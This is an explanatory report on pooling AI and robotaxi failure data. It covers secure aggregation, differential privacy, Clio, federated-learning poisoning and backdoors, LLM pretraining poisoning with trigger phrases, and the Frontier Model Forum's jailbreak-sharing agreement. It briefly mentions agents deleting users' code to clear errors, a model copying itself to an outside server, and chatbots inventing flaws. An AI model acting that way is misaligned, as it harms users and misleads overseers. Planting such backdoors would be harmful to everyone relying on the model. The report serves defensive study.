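### Hiding each contribution in a total

The server needs only the weighted mean of the updates, so it doesn't have to see any single one. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server only the sum of the contributions. According to *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), such methods should stop eavesdropping attacks completely.

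Counts make a simpler example than updates. Suppose that last month A's cars lost track of a pedestrian 4 times, B's 7 times and C's twice. Each pair of operators agrees on a secret number, called a mask: 10 for A and B, 5 for A and C, and 3 for B and C. One operator in each pair adds the mask to its count, and the other subtracts it.

| Operator | Count | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 +5 | 19 |
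| B | 7 | −10 +3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −5 −3 | −6 |
| **Total** | **13** | **0** | **13** |

Every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and the server gets the correct total of 13. Real systems choose masks at random from a huge range and let the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Whatever a participant's true count is, every possible masked number is then equally likely, so the server can't learn anything about the count from that number alone.

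To train a model, each operator multiplies its parameters by its number of clips and masks the results. The server adds up the masked results and divides by the total number of clips, which it can get in the same way. If C's connection fails after A and B have sent their numbers, the server gets 19 instead of A and B's total of 11, because the masks they share with C haven't cancelled. Practical systems let the remaining operators reconstruct the missing masks together.

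Secure aggregation hides each member's count, but the total can still reveal it. If only A and B take part, the total is 11, and each can subtract its own count to get the other's. The three-carmaker rule in PARTS guards against this problem. Comparing two totals can also reveal a member's count. If the server calculates the same month's total with C and then without it, the difference between 13 and 11 is C's count. Members should therefore fix the minimum group size in advance and refuse requests for totals from groups that differ by only one firm.

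Masks also make a false contribution as hard to see as an honest one, which is a disadvantage if a member sends malicious updates.

### Adding noise to the result

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result itself. It does this by adding random noise, and its strength depends on a number called ε (epsilon). Take two sets of data that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A method is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

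P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without the record)

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. When ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so adding or removing one record can't make any result more than 1.65 times as likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the record was there.

For a count, the usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and usually gives small values. One record changes a count by at most 1, so the noise needs a scale of 1/ε = 2, which gives a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8.

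If the operators together had 2,000 hard-braking events, an error of that size would be about 0.14%, which hardly matters. If they had 3 grave failures, the noise would be almost as large as the count, and the published figure would have an 11% chance of being zero or less and an 11% chance of being six or more. The privacy guarantee also weakens with each question analysts ask about the same records. If they ask twelve, each with an ε of 0.5, the combined ε is 6, and the limit of 1.65 rises to about 400.

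The noise in these figures protects one record, and so one person if nobody appears in more than one. Protecting a firm is much harder. If each firm could contribute up to 500 hard-braking events, hiding whether a firm took part would require 500 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. That would make even the total of 2,000 useless. A phone company can hide any one of its million users with little loss of accuracy, but hiding one of three firms means hiding a large share of the data.

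Operators can apply differential privacy to a model by limiting how far each clip can change it and adding noise during training. But the model can then learn very little from a single crash, and the main purpose of pooling failure data is to let everyone learn from one firm's rare event. The privacy guarantee is weaker for groups of records, so the model can still learn from a hazard that appears in many clips. Differential privacy therefore suits common events, but operators need another way to share the rare and serious ones.

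### Summaries of conversations with AI models

AI developers need a way to learn from transcripts without exposing what users typed. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a system that uses language models to report what people do with its assistant without showing analysts the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A language model describes some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
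2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. The system drops clusters that contain few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations, and a model summarises the rest.
4. A model rates the privacy of each summary from 1, for names and other direct identifiers, to 5, for general details only.

A developer could use this to look for failures. It might find a cluster of 340 conversations with the summary "The agent deleted files to clear an error". It could share that summary without any user's code leaving the company, and other developers could then test their own agents for the same behavior.

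Clio doesn't provide a mathematical privacy guarantee as differential privacy does. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could get through several stages if the safeguards fail in the same way, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying anyone in it. Anthropic addresses these risks by auditing the system regularly and using newer models as they become available.

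*CLIOPATRA* treats such summaries as a target for attackers who want private information. One possible weakness is the minimum cluster size. An attacker who can guess roughly what a person wrote could open 49 accounts and send similar messages, so that a cluster with only one real user reaches the minimum of 50.

The minimum also removes some of the most important failures. If an agent wiped a company's code three times in a million conversations, those cases might disappear or end up in a large, harmless-looking cluster about tidying files. Developers could send serious cases to human reviewers instead, but users would then lose some of the privacy the summaries were meant to provide. Clio's safeguards also don't protect the developer, only users. A summary of a model deleting files still discloses a fault, so the developer has the same reasons to withhold it as it would a crash report.

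### Cryptography or a trusted steward?

MITRE, the steward for American carmakers and airlines, holds its members' raw records. A thief, a court order or a dishonest employee could expose many firms' data at once. With federated learning and secure aggregation, there is no central collection of raw records to expose. Firms that would never send their recordings to an outsider might therefore join, and operators can use data they can't legally move abroad.

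The members still need someone to organise the work. In the drug companies' network, Apheris supplies the software and handles contracts and approvals. Eli Lilly lets other companies use its models in return for training on their data. It interviews applicants about the quality of their science and had accepted only about 50 of more than 600. Cryptography reduces how much members must trust the organiser with their data, but they must still trust its decisions about who joins and what they train.

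A steward with the raw data can also do more with it, as MITRE does when it matches carmakers' records to police reports. Federated systems can match records or correct labels too, but the members have to agree on each procedure beforehand, and nobody can look through everyone's data to see what went wrong.

The lack of shared recordings matters most when engineers want to find a cause. Suppose the shared detector gets better at recognising a person lying close to the front of a car. Operator A's engineers can see the improvement, but not which operator's crash produced it or why that car failed. They can run the detector on A's own archive and study any similar clips it finds. They can also ask every operator to count how often its cars lost track of a person within a metre, and use secure aggregation to get the total, but only if they think of that question first. A total of 13 would suggest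 a common problem.

They probably would not have thought to ask about the map error that helped keep the Cruise car moving in San Francisco. Exponent could find the error because it had access to Cruise's records. An averaged model might learn to recognise a person that close to the car, but nobody could tell from its parameters why the car kept moving, and a better detector would not correct the map.

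Operators could combine the two approaches. They could use federated learning and secure totals for frequent events, such as hard braking, where patterns matter more than any single case. After a serious failure, the operator that has the raw logs could investigate and give a steward a written explanation to pass on without the firm's name. The steward would need the right to send questions to the engineers who have the recordings, but would not need the recordings themselves.

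## Poisoned contributions and how to resist them

Waze, Google's navigation app, estimates traffic speeds from its users' phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) created false traffic jams on Waze using programs that imitated phones running the app. A single server could run 1,000 of these simulated cars. One night, the researchers made the cars move at 15 mph for an hour on an empty highway in Texas. Waze showed congestion within five minutes and kept showing it for the rest of the test. The researchers chose places and hours with no real users nearby, and they told Google about the weakness.

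They also inferred that Waze combined conflicting reports by giving extra weight to the larger group of cars. If eight real cars pass at 60 mph and two false ones at 15 mph, the average is 51 mph, but the inferred formula gives 58, which is closer to the true speed. If eight false cars outnumber two real ones, the average is 24 mph and the formula gives 17, which is further from the true speed. Favouring the majority protects against a few false reports, but it helps an attacker who can easily create a majority.

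The researchers therefore proposed a way to make false cars harder to pass off as real. The server would occasionally send one phone a random code to broadcast over Wi-Fi, and a phone in another car within about 80 metres would report the code back. A program on a distant server can't pick up the signal. Over months, these meetings would form a network in which false cars connect to real users only through phones that the attacker has driven around. In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 false ones, the attacker needed at least 500 real phones before detection became no better than guessing. The researchers did not test the whole system on the road. They also warned against ignoring inconsistent reports, because an attacker could then disable the service by sending contradictory ones.

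### Four sources of bad data

The members of a robotaxi data pool are known firms, so the pool can exclude cars that don't exist more easily than Waze can. Bad data can still enter the pool in several ways.

| Source | Example | Why it is hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile outsider | Someone steals a password and submits invented crashes | The entries arrive under a real member's name |
| Compromised vehicle or account | Malicious software changes the labels on one fleet's clips | The member is honest and believes its own data |
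| Member that skews its data | A firm blames other drivers for its software's mistakes | The events are real, and only the descriptions are biased |
| Member that leaves events out | A firm keeps quiet about a near miss with a cyclist | There is no false entry to find |

Most research on poisoning concerns outsiders and compromised devices. Competing firms have more reason to skew or omit data, and existing defenses against attackers do little about omission.

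### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

In federated learning, where members send model updates instead of recordings, an untargeted attack makes the shared model worse at everything. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that a company could gain an advantage by making a competitor's model even a few percentage points less accurate. The victim might never notice, because nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without the attack.

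A backdoor leaves the model working normally except when a particular trigger appears. For example, a shared detector might recognise every pedestrian except those wearing a certain pattern. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes backdoors aimed at rare inputs. In one, an image classifier was trained to label pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Such pictures seldom appear in test data, so ordinary tests don't reveal the fault. The attacks worked when only 0.5% to 1% of the participants were hostile.

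*Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2025) reports that altering less than 10% of one vehicle's training data made a backdoor work 90% of the time when that vehicle learned alone. Averaging its model with models from uncompromised vehicles would usually dilute the effect.

### Robust averaging

Suppose ten members each propose a change to the same parameter of a shared model. Nine are honest and propose 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, which have a mean of 1.0. The tenth proposes −21. The mean of all ten is −1.2, so one member has pushed the model in the wrong direction.

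Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that no rule based on a weighted sum can tolerate even one member that sends whatever it likes. The attacker can always choose a number large enough to outweigh the rest. Other rules limit the influence of extreme values:

| Rule | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add all ten values and divide by ten | −1.2 |
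| Median | Take the midpoint of the two middle values | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest values and average the other eight | 0.975 |
| Krum | Choose the one update that is closest to its neighbours | 1.0 |

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which needs an assumption about the number of attackers. With n members and f attackers, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the others. Here each score uses seven neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.08, while −21 scores more than 3,000. In a real model, the distance covers all the parameters at once, whereas the median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately.

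Attackers can avoid these filters by proposing values close to the honest ones. Suppose seven of eleven members are honest and propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, while the other four agree to propose 0.8. No value looks suspicious. The plain mean is 0.93, compared with an honest mean of 1.0. The median is 0.9, and so is the trimmed mean if the server drops four values from each end. Krum chooses 0.8 because the identical false updates are one another's nearest neighbours. All three filters are less accurate here than the plain mean. The error is small, but the attackers can repeat it for many parameters in every round of training.

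Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, developed this kind of attack. By controlling 20% of the participants, they reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, and they also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. One firm in a pool of five would make up 20% of the members, but it may not be able to do the same alone, because the attack depends on several members colluding. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, notes that with four or six members and a single attacker, an attacker following the standard formula would send the exact average, which does no harm.

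### An honest fleet in the snow

Suppose that all ten members are honest, but nine operate in warm cities and the tenth has just driven through its first blizzard. Its clips show pedestrians half hidden by falling snow, and it proposes a change of 3.0, while the others propose the same nine values as before. The mean is 1.2, so the plain average moves the model some way towards recognising people in snow. The median and Krum still give 1.0 and the trimmed mean gives 1.025, so the rules that removed the attacker's −21 also remove nearly everything the pool could have learned from the blizzard.

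The main difficulty with robust averaging in a pool of failure data is telling rare hazards from attacks. A hazard that only one fleet has met produces an unusual update, and a filter that checks only the numbers can't distinguish it from a poisoned one. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out backdoor attackers also filtered out honest users with unusual data. Filters can also let attacks through. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that honest updates rarely cluster tightly in practice, so Krum can treat an attack placed between them as the consensus.

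Malkani tested these rules on medical data divided among four or six real hospitals or regions. Most of the unweighted rules discounted whichever member sent the most unusual updates. In a heart disease study, this was a Swiss hospital with 6% of the training data. In two other datasets, the rules tended to penalise larger institutions, so having a lot of data doesn't protect an unusual member.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) offers a partial remedy. The server puts the members into small random groups, averages the updates in each group, and then filters the group averages. An unusual member's update stands out less after averaging. But the method needs many members. Malkani explains that it is impossible with four members and that having six leaves only three groups to compare. Krum itself needs at least five members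 to tolerate one attacker.

Giving more weight to firms with more data can make matters worse. In the earlier example of three operators that train a detector together, operator A had 60% of the clips, so a weighted median would equal A's value whatever the other two sent. Malkani measured the effect with skin images, where one centre held 53% of the training data. When that centre attacked, rules that used the weights lost 16 to 25 percentage points of accuracy. Rules that counted each member equally lost only 2 to 4 points to the attack, and another 8 to 10 because the centre no longer contributed honest data.

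In a small pool, the steward should investigate an outlier before discarding it. The steward could ask the tenth operator for a few of its clips, check the weather records for that day, and test whether the operator's update improves the model on other pictures of snow. These checks take staff time, but a pool of ten firms would have few enough outliers to make them practical.

### Checking an update that nobody can see

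Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the members' updates, so the server can't identify an outlier for follow-up. It also can't calculate a median or run Krum in the ordinary way. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that secure aggregation protects confidentiality but can't stop a member from sending a malicious update.

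Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this. They let an operator show the server that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. In the earlier example, three operators added up how often their cars lost track of a pedestrian, and operator C contributed 2. Suppose the operators agree that no honest count could exceed 50.

1. C makes a commitment to its count. This works like a sealed envelope: C can't change the number inside, and nobody else can read it.
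2. C proves that the number is between 0 and 50.
3. C proves that the masked number it sends to the server contains the same count.
4. The server checks the proofs and adds up the masked numbers.

C can no longer ruin the total by submitting −1,000, but it can still submit 0 instead of 2, because the proof shows only that the number is plausible, not that it is true.

*Armadillo* (2025) describes protocols that apply the same idea to model updates. Members prove that their update is within a size limit and that they masked it correctly. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) suggests adding signatures that expose a member who submits twice.

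A size limit is crude, but it treats the honest outlier better than a median does. If no change may exceed 2 in either direction, the attacker who wanted to send −21 can send only −2, and the mean is 0.7 instead of −1.2. The fleet in the snow has to reduce its change from 3.0 to 2, which gives a mean of 1.1. This preserves half of the fleet's effect on the model, whereas the median preserves none. The main drawback is the computation required, so designers of such systems usually ask members to prove only simple statements.

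### How serious is the threat?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the threat of poisoning. Many published attacks assume the attacker controls a quarter of the participants, which for a phone keyboard with a billion installations would mean 250 million phones. With a more realistic 0.1% of participants sending poisoned data, an image classifier's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%, even with plain averaging. In their tests of training among organisations such as banks and hospitals, poisoned data had no effect. They consider direct manipulation of the updates unlikely there, because the attacker would have to break into a professionally run system, or the members would have to risk a breach of contract and criminal charges.

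Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reached a similar conclusion for networks of phones and other devices. Under realistic conditions, several attacks that had looked strong became unreliable or visibly damaged the model. Developers of federated learning software seem unconcerned about the danger, as only three of the 14 platforms the study lists offer robust averaging rules.

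Much of this reassurance doesn't apply to a small pool of firms. In a network of phones, the server picks a few participants at random in each round, so an attacker is seldom chosen. If ten robotaxi operators pooled their data, all of them would take part in every round, and one bad member would be 10% of the pool. Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only untargeted attacks, not backdoors. Fear of prosecution doesn't always keep a large company honest, either. Cruise gave a federal regulator a false crash record.

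*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of an attack on a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The models trained for the study had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

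If AI developers trained models on a shared collection of failure reports, adding more honest reports might not reduce the effect of the false ones. False reports would also be easier to insert there than on the open web, because a member of the pool could upload them directly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker posting comments on websites would have to reach between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into a training set.

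However, the figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) tested whether poisoned training text could make AI agents run an attacker's command on the user's computer. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained an ordinary-looking trigger. Later training on clean data did not remove the backdoor, and the model did as well as an unpoisoned one on normal tasks. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4% of requests.

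These studies suggest that crude attacks that make a model worse at everything pose little risk to a pool of known firms. Backdoors are a more serious risk because they are easy for an insider to plant and ordinary tests miss them. A pool can avoid much of that risk by using failure reports only to test models, not to train them.

### False reports and the curl project

Written reports can also waste the time of the people who read them. Curl is a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet, and the project used to pay people who reported security flaws. Then people began to send it reports written by AI chatbots. Stenberg explains in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop* that many described flaws that did not exist and named functions the chatbot had made up. The reports were long and elaborate, and maintainers had to check each one by hand.

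Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, tried several remedies, according to the open-source news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming reduced the problem without ending it. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that the payments gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

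Rejecting everything written with AI would have been a mistake. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. In a talk that February, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) described AI as bringing the worst and the best at the same time.

A pool of known firms has an advantage over curl, since a member that sends nonsense can't come back under a new name. The pool could also require a sensor log or a reproducible test with every written account, because those are much harder to invent than the account itself. But if it paid for each record, it would recreate the incentive that overwhelmed curl. If it also accepted reports from passengers or chatbot users, it would need paid reviewers to check them.

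### Signed logs

When the members are known companies, ordinary accounting methods may do more than clever averaging. A pool could begin with logs that nobody can quietly change later:

1. Every minute, the car's computer calculates a fingerprint of its recording, a short number that would change if anyone altered the recording.
2. A secure chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key, along with the time and the previous fingerprint.
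3. The car sends the signed fingerprint to the steward, while the operator keeps the recording.

If the steward later asks for the recording of a near miss, the operator must produce a file that matches the fingerprint. Deleting a minute of the recording leaves a gap in the chain. The steward receives pictures and locations only if it asks for them, so the system reveals little in normal use.

A signature proves only that the recording hasn't changed since the car signed it. A hacked car can sign false data, and so can a dishonest operator that controls the car's software. But the operator would have to forge the recording within a minute, before its staff had worked out whether the event would be embarrassing. Cars from rival fleets could also exchange codes when they pass each other, to confirm that each car was where its log places it. The Waze researchers proposed this for phones.

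### Audits and outside records

Signed logs let an auditor check for missing events. Suppose an operator's logs contain 1,000 hard-braking events and the operator has left 50 of them out of the pool. An auditor who picks 60 events at random from the logs and looks for each in the pool has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the operator has hidden only one event, the chance is 6%. Random audits are therefore likely to catch an operator that routinely omits events, but will probably miss a single serious failure that it has chosen to hide.

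Serious crashes usually leave records outside the pool, which a steward can compare with it. Suppose police records list 40 crashes involving an operator's cars, and 36 of them are also in the pool. The operator has reported 90% of the crashes that the police know about. If it has reported 90 crashes in all, and is just as thorough about those the police don't know about, the true total is about 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100.

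That estimate is probably too low. A firm that wanted to hide crashes would report the ones the police had recorded and omit the rest, so its reporting would look more complete than it was. Insurance claims can help because they include minor damage that nobody reports to the police, although a large operator may pay for small repairs itself. Neither source records near misses, so for those the steward has to rely on the logs and on complaints from people who were nearly hit.

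### Penalties

A penalty has to be large enough to make up for the chance of escaping it. If hiding a failure saves a firm $200,000 and the chance of discovery is 10%, the fine must exceed $2 million for honesty to be cheaper. Cruise's three fines totaled about that much. If the chance of discovery is 1%, as it might be for a near miss without witnesses, the fine would need to exceed $20 million, and few firms would sign a contract with that clause. Better detection is therefore a more practical deterrent than larger fines.

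Heavy penalties can also discourage firms from correcting honest mistakes. A pool could treat errors and deliberate falsehoods differently, as aviation's employee reporting programmes do. It could let members correct a record without penalty if they do so before an auditor asks about it, and fine only those who altered or concealed evidence.

Expulsion is simpler to enforce, but it would hardly hurt a dominant operator, which gains little from the pool. Before such an operator joins, the other members would need it to sign a contract that lets them claim damages from it.

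## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement

In March 2025, a small group of firms that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangerous flaws and capabilities. The firms belong to the Frontier ModelForum, an industry-supported non-profit. In June 2026, the Forum's director told Congress that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

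### What members can share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The examples include data poisoning and jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who is behind an attack and how to recognise it.
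- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The agreement is narrow by design. It concerns risks to national security and public safety, and only members receive the information.

Recipients can use the shared information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, strengthening safeguards, detecting attacks, planning for incidents, and generating training data to fix known safety gaps. A member therefore can't use a rival's warning to win over the rival's customers or to build a better general product.

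This limit also helps protect trade secrets. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property, but it hasn't explained how they work. The limit would be hard to enforce, because only the recipient knows what its engineers did with the data, and training a model to recognise disguised requests might also make it better at understanding ordinary ones.

### One jailbreak, from discovery to repair

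Suppose a tester at developer A finds that disguising a request in a certain way gets the company's model to give advice about a dangerous pathogen. The Forum has not published a step-by-step procedure, so the details here are invented, but they fit its rules:

1. A's staff reproduce the flaw, start to repair it, and confirm that the agreement covers it.
2. A decides to share it, which it is free not to do.
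3. A writes a description and 200 test prompts. It leaves out customers' data and the design of its own filters, and sends the rest through the Forum's confidential channel.
4. Developer B's safety team tries the prompts on its own model, and 60 of them work.
5. B trains its model to refuse such requests and sets its monitoring software to flag accounts that make them. When B tries 200 new prompts, only 4 work.

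Without seeing A's model or any user's conversations, B has repaired a flaw that its own testers might have missed for months. Jailbreaks suit this kind of exchange because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others.

The Forum had tried something similar before the agreement, briefing researchers at other member firms on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users.

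### When a model misbehaves by itself

Most of the Forum's examples involve people who attack or misuse a model. None describes a model that does something harmful unprompted, such as an agent that deletes a company's code to clear an error.

Two phrases might cover such behaviour. One refers to weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality", although all the examples that follow it are attacks. The other is "model autonomy", listed among the capabilities of concern. A developer that found its model could copy itself to an outside server would have good grounds to tell the other members. The code deletion would probably be out of scope, because it threatens one customer rather than public safety. Unexpected behaviour by a member's own model therefore seems to qualify only if it reveals a severe risk, and even then it depends on how members read the categories.

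The agreement leaves out many of the records that most resemble crash reports. That may also explain why six competitors could agree to it, because they all want to stop outsiders from jailbreaking models, whereas a model's own mistakes mainly embarrass its developer.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief argues that people often confuse three activities:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
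|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments | A company and an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

The Forum thinks that companies should generally share near misses voluntarily rather than be legally required to report them. If the law required companies to report every anomaly, regulators would struggle to find the serious ones. The Forum also warns that companies "will rationally limit what they share" if taking part exposes them to reporting duties.

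If a law gave companies two weeks to report any serious flaw they learned of, A's lawyers might well advise it not to send its jailbreak to the five other members. Sending it would create a dated record of what A knew, and each of the other members might have to investigate and report on its own model.

Aviation's confidential reporting system partly supports this argument, but NASA runs it and is independent of the airlines. The Forum's board has one employee from each member company, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Those companies would have to obey any wider reporting law. Medical devices are a counterexample, since mandatory malfunction reporting has produced a useful record of near misses, though a voluntary system might produce franker reports.

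GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, instead recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of the serious ones. Kara points out that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators. When sharing is purely voluntary, outsiders can't tell whether members share their worst near misses or only the flaws they are comfortable admitting.

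GovAI also wants to test safe harbours for candid, early reports, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile. A law could also specify that a warning from another company does not by itself start a reporting deadline. B could then accept A's warning without legal risk, but A would still have to report a serious near miss involving its own model.

### What the first year produced

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

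The Forum hasn't described any of those improvements. Its page on information sharing lists three public updates, and none gives the number of items shared, members that contributed or flaws repaired. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, wrote of the agreement that "details on implementation and use are unclear".

One possible example concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to the blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. In August, an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, said that American companies were not working together to stop distillation, because they feared antitrust law. Both reports could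 be right if the companies exchange warning signs but don't take joint action, such as blocking the same accounts.

The Forum has a good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but it could publish totals without that risk. If it announced, for example, that members had shared 140 items and that 90 had led to a repair, nobody could use those numbers to work out how to attack a model. NASA publishes how many reports it receives and how many alerts it issues. The Forum's account of its first year is plausible, but without similar figures outsiders can't tell whether members shared information every week or sent only a handful of messages.

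### Why competitors want legal cover

Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A warning about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk because it makes products better. But if one company adds that it will delay its next model until it has fixed the flaw, and a competitor then delays its own, a customer could allege that the two had agreed to hold back their products. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 similarly accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In the United States, a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times its damages.

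Sharing can create other kinds of liability. A's warning could become evidence against A, and B might look negligent if an attacker used the jailbreak after B received the warning but before B acted on it.

For ordinary computer security, Congress dealt with both problems in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act lets companies share signs of an attack, and defences against it, with each other and with the government. It exempts this sharing, but not price-fixing, from antitrust law. According to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, it also limits liability, exempts shared information from freedom-of-information requests, and lets companies keep legal privilege over what they share. The law creates no duty to act on a warning.

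Congress gave these protections an expiry date, and they have lapsed twice:

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Temporary extension |
| End of January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Renewed, with retroactive effect |
| 30 September to 11 December 2026 | Temporary extension |

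*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share a warning could not have relied on that. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and review how they shared information.

Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend the act again (Matishak, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief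 reprieve*, 2026).

Even when it is in force, the act only partly suits AI. It clearly covers a hacker who breaks into a developer's servers to steal a model, but it fits poorly with a jailbreak that produces advice about a pathogen, because the user hasn't broken into anything.

### A proposed exemption for AI

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in July 2026 to fill this gap. According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), the bill would let companies share information about AI security risks such as theft, distillation and the weaponisation of American models. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

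The bill also covers loss of control over AI systems, a danger from the models themselves that the Forum names less clearly. A related House amendment from June, published by the House Rules Committee, includes risks that arise during training and testing. Its definition covers severe harms such as weapons and the disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent that deleted one firm's code would probably not qualify. Because the bill concerns antitrust law, an injured customer could probably still sue over a flaw the developer knew about.

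Supporters argue that legal protection would remove the "excuse for staying silent", as Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI put it in a statement released by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026). However, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't need a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks for more than a year without an exemption. Existing law therefore seems to allow companies to share flaws, and the legal uncertainty matters more for joint action.

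The strongest opposition is to a different, much broader exemption that would let companies slow AI development together. The Trump administration dismissed that request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could protect the leading firms from competition. A warning about a jailbreak does not restrict what anyone sells, so Congress could protect it separately.

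Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Claims Journal said in mid-September that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

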